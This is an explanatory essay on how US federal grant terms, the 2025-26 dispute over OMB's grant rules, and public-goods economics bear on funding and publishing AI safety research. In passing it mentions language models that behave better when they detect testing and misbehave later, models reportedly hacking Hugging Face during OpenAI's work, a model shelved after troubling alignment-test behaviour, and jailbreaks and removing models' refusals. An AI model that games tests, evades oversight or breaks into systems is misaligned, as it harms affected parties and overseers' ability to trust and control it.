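# Government grants for AI research as funding for public goods: how grant terms shape safety work and publication

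## How public money reaches AI research

Governments pay for much of the academic research on artificial intelligence (AI) through grants. A grant funds work that serves a public purpose, and the agency that awards it takes no substantial part in that work. One argument for spending taxes this way is that the results can help people who did not pay for them. If a university team finds a reliable way to catch a dangerous fault in AI systems, every company that runs such systems can use it, and the people who depend on those systems are a little safer. This only happens if the grant lets the team study the fault and publish its findings, leaves control of the method with someone who will share it, and lasts long enough for the team to finish.

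In the United States, grant terms come from several layers of rules. As of December 2026, the government-wide layer is in dispute. The White House budget office wants to rewrite it, universities and scientific societies are fighting the rewrite, and Congress has delayed the outcome until at least 11 December.

### What AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour, failure or misuse. A university might propose very different projects in this field. One team might build tests for whether a language model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, since such a model could pass its safety checks and misbehave later. Another might try to make a car's vision system detect conditions unlike its training data, such as thick fog, and hand back control before it misjudges a pedestrian. A third might measure how cheaply someone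 can remove a downloadable model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then look for a training method that makes this harder.

The boundary between AI safety research and ordinary engineering is unclear. Work that makes a system more reliable usually makes it more useful too, and a researcher can describe the same project as either one, depending on who is funding it.

### The life of an award

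Suppose the language-model team applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds research across most of the sciences. Congress must first pass a statute that authorizes a programme and, separately, appropriate money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The agency then designs the programme within the limits of the statute.

Appropriated money does not reach a laboratory until an agency awards it. On 21 September 2026, nine days before the fiscal year ended, Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants and had made significantly fewer awards than usual.

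To spend the money, the agency issues a funding notice, which announces a competition and sets out its aims, criteria and restrictions. The notice is the first filter on subject matter. For example, a notice limited to work on medical devices excludes a team working on language models, however good its idea.

The team writes a proposal, with a budget and a plan for managing and sharing its data. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work. It receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. Roughly one proposal in five succeeds, so applicants together spend about 620 hours on proposals for every award.

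Experts in the subject judge the proposals on merit and advise the agency, which makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the agency generally picks these reviewers and may bring them in from outside.

If the agency approves the proposal, the university receives an award with terms and conditions. NSF issues these in dated sets and tells applicants that awards made on or after 1 October 2024 carry the set with that date. The team then runs its experiments, keeps records, charges only permitted costs to the grant, reports to NSF and publishes. Auditors may examine the spending, and the agency closes out the award at the end. The Uniform Guidance (Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 2 CFR), which sets the government-wide rules for grants, covers this process in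 separate subparts for the steps before an award, the duties after it, costs and audits.

### Which rule prevails, and where publication terms come in

The rules for a federal award are ranked, and when two conflict, the higher one prevails. The statute that authorizes the programme is at the top. Federal regulations come next, both the agency's own and the Uniform Guidance. The Congressional Research Service places agency guidance and the terms of the individual award together on the lowest level. NSF's main guidance is the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, and NSF instructs applicants to follow 2 CFR where the two differ.

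A term that affects publication can enter at any of these levels. Congress can write one into law. The Uniform Guidance sets out which costs a grant may cover, so a change there can determine whether a team may use grant money for publication charges, the fees that journals ask of authors, often in return for making a paper free to read. Agency policy can require researchers to share their work. Akashian (2026), in a notice to researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, listed three newly revised parts of NSF's manual, which cover public access to research products, the sharing of results, and the data plan included in each proposal. A funding notice can add a restriction for a single competition. The agency can also put a condition into an individual award, which the team may not see until it has won.

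A rule's rank is a poor guide to where change comes from, though. The Uniform Guidance directly binds only federal agencies. It reaches universities through those agencies, which must normally adopt it in their own regulations. NSF did this in December 2014 and has never amended the regulation since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Yet when the budget office gave agencies a broader power in 2020 to end awards that no longer suited their priorities, NSF had that power in its general grant conditions by that November.

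How NSF could do so without a new regulation is not settled. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, exempts grants from its requirement of public notice and comment, so on one reading an agency may write new guidance directly into its award terms. Another reading is that the 2014 regulation automatically incorporated later amendments, but courts don't usually read a reference to a specific numbered rule that way. Under either reading, NSF could add a new clause on publication to a researcher's award conditions without public rulemaking.

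Grant terms can also change quickly. On 8 December 2025, NSF issued a supplement to its grant manual, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), which took effect the same day and overrode parts of the manual for new awards.

### How much money is involved

NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. The figure comes from its web page *Super Intelligence*, whose title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 on government terminology. The page covers the research that NSF has supported as AI since the early 1960s. The total includes research on AI itself, the use of AI to speed up discovery in other sciences, and studies of AI's effects on the economy and society.

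NSF does not report what share of its funding goes to safety research, and no sound public figure seems to exist. Somebody could search the agency's awards for words such as "robust" or "trustworthy" and add up the amounts, but the total would depend heavily on the words chosen, because much work on reliability could be classed as either safety or engineering. Any published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its author separated the two.

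### The dispute over the rulebook

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, influences other federal agencies' grants by writing the Uniform Guidance, though it makes no grants itself.

The present dispute dates to 7 August 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which required OMB to revise the Uniform Guidance. NSF began to adjust before OMB had proposed any changes. It postponed the next edition of its manual, as the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told its researchers, and cited the order as background in the December 2025 supplement.

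On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies, including NSF, published the proposed rewrite. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gives as its aims better oversight of tax money, a clearer legal status for the rules and less burden on recipients. OMB argued that grants under the previous administration had served a "woke" agenda. For NSF it relied on a 2024 Senate committee report, which classed 27 per cent of the agency's new grants that year as supporting diversity initiatives or "far-left perspectives". That figure depends on the committee's own classification. OMB's other examples of waste included "AI-powered social media censorship tools". This example could affect safety researchers, because work on detecting AI-made disinformation belongs to the misuse side of their field and an unsympathetic official might classify it as censorship.

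Much of the proposal concerns who makes decisions about grants. Programme goals would have to align with the administration's policies, senior appointees would review awards before agencies issued them, and an agency could end an award whenever it judged that doing so was in its own interest. In *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, van Deelen (2026) noted that the plan would also limit federal money for publication fees and international collaboration.

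A less conspicuous change would turn OMB's guidance into a regulation. Later amendments would then bind both agencies and universities from a date OMB chooses, without further rulemaking by the agencies. OMB's concern about delay is fair, since the Department of Health and Human Services did not begin to adopt the 2020 amendments until October 2024 and conceded that its lateness had confused the people it funds. The legal basis for the change is weaker. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law under which one of its officials gives "direction and leadership to the executive branch" on financial management, and universities are outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service observes that the law does not expressly cover them and that no federal court appears to have ruled on whether it does.

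The comment period closed on 13 July with almost half a million responses, and opponents were already threatening to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The University of Michigan and others asked OMB to withdraw the plan. OMB still meant to finish by 1 October.

Section 157 of Public Law 119-103, a stopgap funding law the president signed on 2 September 2026, bars OMB from finalizing its rewrite of the Uniform Guidance, or any substantially similar rule, through 11 December. The existing guidance stays in force until then.

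The accounting and consulting firm BDO stresses in *More Than a Funding Extension* that executive orders still apply despite the block, and that agencies keep their existing powers, including any right to end an award that is already in its terms. Agencies can also try to adopt similar rules of their own. Quinn (2026) reported in *Higher Ed Groups Bash ED Proposal to Allow More Grant Terminations* that by late September the Education Department had received more than 5,500 comments on a plan to let its secretary cancel grants "for convenience". In November a coalition that included the Association of American Universities complained to Congress that the administration was changing grant rules anyway, according to Knott (2026) in *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*.

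NSF, by contrast, removed the OMB proposals it had included in the first draft of its replacement manual, the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*. It announced the second draft on 28 October, after more than 3,000 comments, and said it would wait for final government-wide rules. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, thanked NSF in particular for dropping a ban on using grant money for publication costs, which had contradicted NSF's own requirement for immediate public access. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that NSF also gave up its plan to make grants easier to cancel. Some restrictions on work with foreign partners remain in a weaker form. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that research groups were still objecting to them on 4 December.

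As of 7 December 2026, the rewrite is still a proposal, and its immediate future depends on the next funding law. Congress has not completed its annual spending bills, so another stopgap is most likely, as Trapnell (2026) explained in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. None of the Senate Appropriations Committee's bills would renew the block. However, the committee's Republican chair, Susan Collins, supports using the stopgap to extend it, and Democrats intend to push for an extension, according to Quinn (2026) in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule*.

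If the block lapses, OMB may publish a final rule as soon as it has one ready. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* points out that OMB has made no public statement on its review of the comments, so nobody outside knows how close a final rule is. The foundation adds that a final rule generally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication, which would mean mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

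The date of the language-model team's award may therefore matter a good deal. BDO expects existing awards to stay under the version of the guidance that was in force when the agency made them. But it also warns that agencies may keep amending award documents and general conditions in the meantime, so an early date gives only partial protection.

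## Why research can be a public good

The agencies, universities and politicians who disagree about federal grant rules mostly agree that taxpayers should fund some research. The usual economic argument is that research can produce a public good, a term economists define more narrowly than it suggests. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep out people who have not paid.

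A published method for catching a fault in a language model fits this definition well. A hundred companies can use it on the same afternoon without getting in one another's way, and once the paper is free online its authors have no practical means of charging readers. An hour on a rented AI chip is the opposite. While one team has the chip another cannot use it, and the owner can lock out anyone who doesn't pay. Some goods have only one of the two properties, so there are four kinds in all:

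| | Excludable | Not easily excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour on a rented chip | Common resource: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a subscription database | Public good: a published method |

Something can be good for the public without being a public good. Free flu jabs are a sensible use of taxes, but each dose is a private good because only one person can use it and the clinic can turn people away. The lower risk of infection for everybody else is a public good, because one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's and nobody can be excluded. Like the doses, chips that NSF gave to a university would be private goods, even if they served an excellent purpose.

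The economist Paul Samuelson put the theory into mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He defined collective goods by non-rivalry alone, meaning that one person's consumption causes "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". Murray Rothbard, who quotes the definition in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, could not see why the government should be involved with such goods. Part of the reason is non-excludability, because private suppliers struggle to get paid when they can't keep non-payers from using a good. Non-excludability became part of the textbook definition later, largely through the economist Richard Musgrave.

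Few goods completely fit the orthodox definition of a public good, which James Buchanan called "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Knowledge comes closer than most. It is non-rival by nature, and no contract can change that, but whether it is excludable depends on what people do with it. The fault-catching method is a public good if the team publishes it, and a club good if a company keeps it behind a licence. A grant term can therefore determine which of the two the taxpayer gets.

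### Samuelson's condition

A shopper buys another loaf if it is worth the price to that shopper. This doesn't work for a public good, because everyone uses the same unit at once. Samuelson's solution was to add up what the unit is worth to all of them. A society should keep providing the good until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (what one more unit is worth to them), n is the number of people who benefit, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that extra unit costs to provide.

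Suppose three AI developers could all use the results of a testing project that costs $1 million a month. The first month of testing is worth $600,000 to each of them, the second $500,000, the third $400,000 and the fourth $300,000. The combined value to all three is $1.8 million, $1.5 million, $1.2 million and $900,000. The project should stop after the third month, because the fourth would cost more than its combined value. But no developer acting alone would pay for even the first month, because it is worth only $600,000 to each of them.

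The condition is hard to apply because, as Samuelson pointed out, people have a selfish reason to misreport what a public good is worth to them. A developer will understate the benefit if its share of the cost depends on its answer, and exaggerate it if somebody else is paying. No agency can observe the left-hand side of the equation, and NSF relies on expert reviews as a rough substitute.

### A $9 million result and three developers

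Many research projects are all or nothing, so they are worth funding if the total benefit exceeds the total cost. Suppose a result costs $9 million to find and is worth $4 million to each of three developers. No developer will pay for it alone, because it would lose $5 million. Two developers sharing the cost would lose $1 million between them. All three could pay $3 million each and each gain $1 million, but each has a reason to claim that the result is worth less to it and that the others should pay more.

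A fourth developer with the same interest makes agreement even harder. Any three can now cover the cost, so each would rather stay out and get $4 million of benefit without paying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists such spillovers among the reasons AI companies underinvest in safety research, though how well that research fits the definition of a public good is a separate question.

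Now suppose a government agency pays the $9 million. If the researchers publish, the three original developers gain $12 million between them, $3 million more than the grant cost. If one developer keeps the result to itself, the benefit is $4 million, $5 million less than the grant cost. The research and its cost are the same in both cases, so whether the grant was worth making depends on the publication term.

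This calculation leaves out licensing and the economic cost of taxes. A developer that owned the result might license it to the other two, which would recover some or all of the missing $8 million, depending on the price. A Belfer Center paper on research policy argues more broadly that publicly funded work need not always enter the public domain, because giving the rights to whoever did the research is sometimes the best way to get it developed and spread. Taxes also cost the economy more than they raise, since they discourage some work and investment. If that adds 20 per cent to the cost of the grant, the total is $10.8 million, which is still $1.2 million less than the published result is worth.

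### Nelson and Arrow on why markets underinvest

The idea that nobody can capture the full benefit of pure science is old. A Cato Institute (2020) brief, which disputes the case for public science, traces it from Francis Bacon in 1605 to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research and in 1945 urged the government to keep funding science in peacetime. The modern economic version comes from Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

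Nelson's argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict what basic research will turn up, and its uses often lie far from the field where it began.
2. A company with a narrow range of products can use only part of what it discovers. It often cannot patent the rest, because much of it consists of facts about nature.
3. The company therefore gains less from its research than society does.
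4. A company in search of profit stops spending when another dollar of research brings it only a dollar in return. At that point society would still gain more than a dollar from further research.

Companies left to themselves will therefore do too little basic research, but a whole country may not, because governments and universities also pay for research and might already have filled the gap. Nelson argued that the gap remained, since companies were still doing some basic research for profit. If a dollar of research repays a company that captures only part of the benefit, it must be worth more than a dollar to society, so more of it is worth doing. This assumes that an extra dollar buys as much at a university as in a company laboratory. But basic research is not a uniform commodity with a single price, and Nelson conceded that he could not make the case airtight.

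He also saw why the market could not easily correct itself. Research does the most good when everyone can see the results, but a company profits most by keeping them from its rivals. Society could rely on very large companies that sell in many markets and can use almost anything they discover, but this would mean accepting near-monopolies in several of those markets. The biggest technology companies, which pay for a great deal of AI research, come close to fitting this description.

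Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why the market for knowledge works badly. Knowledge costs the same to produce whether one company uses it or a thousand do, a property Arrow called indivisibility. Once the knowledge exists, any price above the cost of passing it on will deter some people who could have used it. But a price equal to that cost leaves nothing to pay for the research.

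A seller of information may have trouble charging for it, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it. Patents and secrecy help with this, but the better an owner captures the value of an invention, the fewer other people get to use it.

Research is also risky. An investor would like to insure against failure, but a fully insured researcher has less reason to succeed, so the market offers little such insurance. As a result, cautious companies avoid risky projects. A government that funds thousands of projects can absorb many failures.

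Arrow concluded that a free market will underinvest in research, especially basic research. He proposed funding from the government or another body that does not have to make a profit. But he was comparing the market with an ideal. An actual agency may choose poor projects or attach terms that restrict access to good results, and then it could do no better than the market.

### The cost of using knowledge

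Both arguments assume that knowledge is cheap to pass on. The sociologist Michel Callon disputed this in his lecture *Is Science a Public Good?* (1994). A scientific paper is useless to people without the training, instruments and colleagues to apply it, and these can be very expensive to acquire.

Suppose each of the three developers in the example has to pay engineers to get the published result working. If that costs each developer $500,000, the total benefit falls to $10.5 million, and the $9 million grant is still worthwhile. At $1 million each, the benefit equals the grant. At $2 million each, the benefit is only $6 million, which is $3 million less than the grant, even though the researchers published everything.

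These costs do not make the knowledge rival, since one developer's engineers can learn to use it without hindering another's. They do make it harder to use, even though nobody charges for access. A funder can reduce them by requiring working code and clear documentation along with the paper, so the objection is partly an argument for better grant terms. Callon himself still supported public funding, because he thought that markets tend to settle on a few established lines of research and that public money should keep others alive.

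The British biochemist Terence Kealey and the economist Martin Ricketts proposed a different model in *Modelling Science as a Contribution Good* (2014), in which people who do research get more out of other people's discoveries than people who do not. A company that contributes nothing then gains little by waiting, so the free-rider problem largely disappears. The remaining difficulty is reaching critical mass, because contributing is worthwhile only if enough others do it too.

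This is a fair description of AI laboratories, which need skilled researchers of their own to use what others publish. It fits less well when the people who benefit could never contribute, such as pedestrians who are safer because cars return control to their drivers in fog. If a field has too few contributors to get started, a grant is one way to supply them.

### Whether public money displaces private money

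In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), Kealey argued that public spending on civilian research and development (R&D) reduces private spending by more than the government contributes, so total spending falls. He compared Japan, where the government paid for little civilian R&D, with Britain, where it paid for a lot. Japan's total spending on civilian R&D was a larger share of its national income, and its high-tech industry was more competitive.

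In the three-developer example, displacement would mean that the developers were about to pay $3 million each when the agency awarded the grant. The grant would then save them $9 million and produce no additional knowledge.

In *A Science Funding Contrarian* (1997), a review of Kealey's book for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nelson agreed that government attempts to build particular technologies for civilian markets had mostly been expensive failures, with the European aircraft maker Airbus as an exception. But he thought Kealey had overlooked American agriculture, where public research had brought enormous returns, and even Kealey's own field of medicine, where companies develop drugs with private money but depend heavily on publicly funded knowledge.

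Kealey and Nelson also disagreed about what it means that companies sometimes pay for basic research. Kealey took this as a sign that basic research is not a public good. Nelson replied that other companies benefit from that research too, which suggests that it is a public good. He added that non-rivalry is by itself a good enough reason for public funding, because even when a company can keep basic knowledge secret, everyone else who could have used it loses out.

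Nelson makes the better argument about the definition in this exchange, but the definition doesn't show how much private money a grant displaces. Comparing Japan and Britain doesn't show this either, because the two countries differed in many other ways. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of government support for computing, stressed that open, exploratory research guides and complements companies' own R&D. If so, private spending should hold steady or rise when public spending rises, and economists have since found ways to test this.

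### Evidence from medical grants

The main difficulty in measuring how public research funding affects private patenting is that agencies direct money to promising fields, where companies would probably have invested anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Committees organized by scientific topic score the applications. Each institute, usually focused on a disease or part of the body, then funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out.

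Applications just above the cut-off are much like those just below it. In some years, more than half of the borderline applications in a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, happen to fall above the cut-off, so the area receives extra funding that has little to do with its promise. The researchers used this extra funding to estimate how grants affected later patents by private companies. Their data covered 14,085 combinations of disease, topic and year.

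An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. The researchers counted all related patents, including those that did not cite NIH-funded work, because this total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private money. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. A simpler method that does not use the windfalls gives a much more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but it is more exposed to the original problem that funding goes to areas that already look promising.

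Consistent with Nelson's argument, there were also benefits in unexpected areas. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 extra patents for the disease the institute was responsible for and 2.2 for other diseases.

Patents are an awkward measure of a public good because they exist to exclude people, but the science behind these patents was open. Azoulay and colleagues traced the path from grants to patents through published papers, and found that patents held by the grant-winning scientists accounted for only a small part of the grants' effect on patenting. After twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of the grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

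### Evidence from the whole economy

Medical research may be unusual. Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from any single programme may not represent public research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens instead studied the entire US economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), and last revised their estimates in December 2025.

They collected data on the R&D appropriations of five agencies (the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, NIH and NSF) from 1947 to 2019. For each of 257 large changes, they read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made it. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as increases in stimulus packages, because those conditions could affect productivity on their own. Then they followed the economy for 15 years after the remaining changes, controlling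 for factors including earlier productivity, private R&D and stock prices.

Their main outcome was total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. They looked at increases in civilian appropriations large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 per cent. Business productivity barely changed for several years, then rose to about 0.2 per cent higher after fifteen years. Public infrastructure such as schools and roads grew over the same period, so the researchers subtracted its likely contribution.

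The remainder implied a return of 140 to 210 per cent, meaning that one more dollar in the stock of civilian R&D raises the country's annual output by $1.40 to $2.10, before subtracting depreciation of roughly 16 per cent a year. An earlier estimate put the return to society from private R&D at 55 per cent. One possible reason for the gap is that basic research receives 34 per cent of federal civilian R&D spending, compared with 6 per cent of private R&D spending.

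Private R&D rose slightly after the civilian increases, by at most 20 cents for each federal dollar, whereas Kealey's theory predicts a fall.

Estimates for defence research were inconclusive, some negative and others positive. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may limit its spillovers. They note that defence money goes more to development than to basic research, and that its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. The contrast with civilian research is therefore only weak evidence that openness matters, though it is consistent with the three-developer example.

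The 140 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast of the return on a grant for AI research. The estimates are averages over the whole post-war period, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that returns may be different in future. Much of the estimates' precision comes from the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out NASA, the central estimates stayed similar in most versions but became far less certain, and in one version a return of zero could no longer be ruled out. Productivity statistics also miss much of the value of preventing an accident.

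In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) show that the high returns broadly fit other evidence on what society gains from R&D. They also estimate that US productivity would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent if Congress appropriated all the R&D money it authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

### The case that AI grew out of federal grants

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to AI in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, a paper for the Computing Research Association. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Developers now use it in all the major AI systems. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025 for work on it that went back decades. NSF had supported Barto's research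 through programmes in robotics, AI and cognitive science.

The reasoning is close to Nelson's. Nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from, so the government should support a wide range of basic research, including ideas that companies would struggle to profit from. Taufer and colleagues also worry about AI research becoming concentrated in industry. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022, and OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million developing GPT-4, which few universities could match. Independent researchers need access to the leading companies' systems to evaluate them, but the companies have little incentive to help people who might become competitors.

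This history shows only that federal grants paid for ideas that companies later found valuable. Companies might have reached those ideas by themselves, and one famous success is weak evidence about the average grant. Companies have published foundational work too. In 2017, researchers mostly at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Taufer and colleagues may also have a stake in the argument, since they are mostly university scientists, whose field would receive the money, and NSF helped pay for their paper.

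Even so, reinforcement learning fits what Nelson described in 1959 well. Much of its commercial value came decades later, in language models that the reviewers of Barto's early proposals could hardly have foreseen. Because Barto and Sutton published their work, any laboratory could build on it without asking them.

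## Whether AI safety research is a public good

Barto and Sutton's work on reinforcement learning eventually made money for companies that had not paid for it. Safety research often has benefits that never appear in anyone's revenue, such as accidents that don't happen. The case for funding it with public grants has four premises:

1. The results of safety research help people who did not pay for it.
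2. Whoever pays for the research cannot capture enough of the benefit to make it worthwhile.
3. Companies therefore do too little of it.
4. Grants on open terms, which let researchers publish and let anyone use the results, correct the shortfall.

The case is stronger for some safety research than for the rest, and grants can disappoint even where companies do too little.

### Safety, knowledge and tools

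The term "AI safety" refers to several things, some of which an owner can withhold more easily than others. For example, a car's vision system that detects fog lowers the risk to every pedestrian on the road, including those who will never buy a car. That lower risk is a public good that the carmaker cannot withhold from them.

The carmaker can keep the knowledge of how the detector works secret, at least for a while. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that such secrets tend to get out. Even when intellectual property restricts a technique for a time, the technique ends up influencing practice across the field, where free preprints and open-source code have been the norm. That norm could change, though, because companies have more reason to guard a technique as it becomes more valuable.

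Tools such as tests and datasets are the easiest to withhold. A collection of foggy road images costs almost nothing to copy, but its owner can put it behind a password. A test also becomes less useful if developers train their systems on its images, because a high score no longer shows that a system can handle fog it has never seen. One developer's careless use can make a test less useful for everyone, so a funder may do better to let a team hold back some of its test images than to require it to release them all.

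| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk to bystanders | No | Hardly ever |
| Knowledge of a method | No | Yes, while it stays secret |
| Tests and datasets | Sometimes, if developers train on them | Yes, easily |
| Chips and researchers' time | Yes | Yes |

Grants mostly buy knowledge and tools. Taxpayers want the lower risk, and they get it only if developers put the research to use.

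### Who benefits and who can charge

Safety research can help people who did not pay for it, because AI systems can harm people who never use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, gives the example of systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, which does not appear in the developer's accounts. A method that blocked such images would help people who have no dealings with the developer.

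A published safety method has wide benefits only if it works on more than one system and developers use it. A fix that depends on a quirk of one company's model helps hardly anyone else, even if the company publishes every detail.

It is harder to tell whether the payer can capture enough of the benefit to justify funding the research. In the three-developer example, no developer would pay the $9 million alone. If the result had been worth $10 million to one of them, that developer would have paid for it without a grant. Spillovers alone therefore don't justify public money. The justification depends on how much of the benefit comes back to the developer through sales, avoided lawsuits and reputation, which varies a lot by type of harm.

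A company's incentive to invest in safety may also depend on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competitors build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates further down the chain. This theoretical result suggests that underinvestment is most likely in research on the underlying models, such as work on models that behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

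### Why companies pay for safety themselves

Companies have good reasons to solve some safety problems on their own. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Trout points out that this unreliability probably slows AI adoption in areas such as finance, so a company that fixed it would win customers. Competition should produce plenty of research on frequent faults that customers notice.

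Companies will also delay or give up a product over safety. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but dropped it in September after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

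OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that it paused training new models for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. It then added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly, and the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was delayed by some weeks.

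Delays like these are expensive, so competition evidently leaves some room for caution. But the two-week pause came after an incident, and Anthropic made a different choice under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, days before its rival OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work. Anthropic may have been right, but the public has few ways to check.

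OpenAI protects its own customers and reputation when it cancels the release of a faulty model, but if it pays for safety research and publishes the method, much of the benefit goes to competitors.

Companies still publish some safety work. In a September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described how it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also reported that new training techniques had made the model much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules. Such reports help customers and regulators judge a product, but another developer can copy the improvement only if it also learns how the techniques work.

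One selfish reason to share methods as well as results is that an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American plant operators realised that each of them could suffer for another's mistakes, as Trout recounts. They set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice. AI developers have a similar interest in their rivals' safety. However, the industry's reputation is a public good among its members, so each has a reason to let the others protect it.

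### The research that companies neglect

Trout accepts that competition produces safety research but thinks it produces the wrong mix. Preventing a rare catastrophe, such as an AI agent disabling critical infrastructure, doesn't reliably give a company an advantage over its rivals. Start-ups plan even less for the long term because they may not survive if they fall behind. Exploratory research also has high upfront costs, which adds to the problem of spillovers. Trout concedes that much safety research only improves established methods, and that it is unclear how much exploratory work the field will need.

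Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the survey's examples included frequent, less serious faults such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks, but opinions about priorities do not measure what anyone spends. Trout also points to reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. This evidence all predates OpenAI's delays in 2026.

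Spending figures would be better evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relied on economic theory and research in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

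*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect too little caution even from a company that takes its own risks seriously. Two companies race to deploy a powerful system. The winner takes the whole market, but a disaster would ruin them both. The leader gains from deploying if

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

where V is the value of winning, I is the cost of the investment, p is the probability that deployment goes safely, and D is the cost of ruin to one company. For society the cost of ruin is 2D, because the other company suffers too, so the prize must be larger before deployment is worthwhile.

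Suppose the investment costs $10 billion, ruin would cost each company $50 billion, and deployment has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The leader will deploy for any prize above $16.7 billion, but society gains only if the prize exceeds $22.2 billion. With a prize of $20 billion, the leader deploys too early.

The same reasoning applies to research. If a safety project raised the chance of success to 95 per cent, it would be worth $3.5 billion to a leader that was going to deploy anyway, and $6 billion to the two companies together. The leader would refuse to pay $5 billion for it, even though the companies would jointly gain. The model counts only the two competitors, so if failure also harmed other people, the gap between the project's value to the leader and its total value would be wider.

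Of the three safety projects that a university might propose, the fog detector has the weakest claim to a grant, because carmakers can profit from it by selling safer cars. The project on downloadable models has a stronger claim. A developer earns little by preventing strangers from misusing its model, and it may not want anyone to measure how cheaply its safeguards can be removed.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

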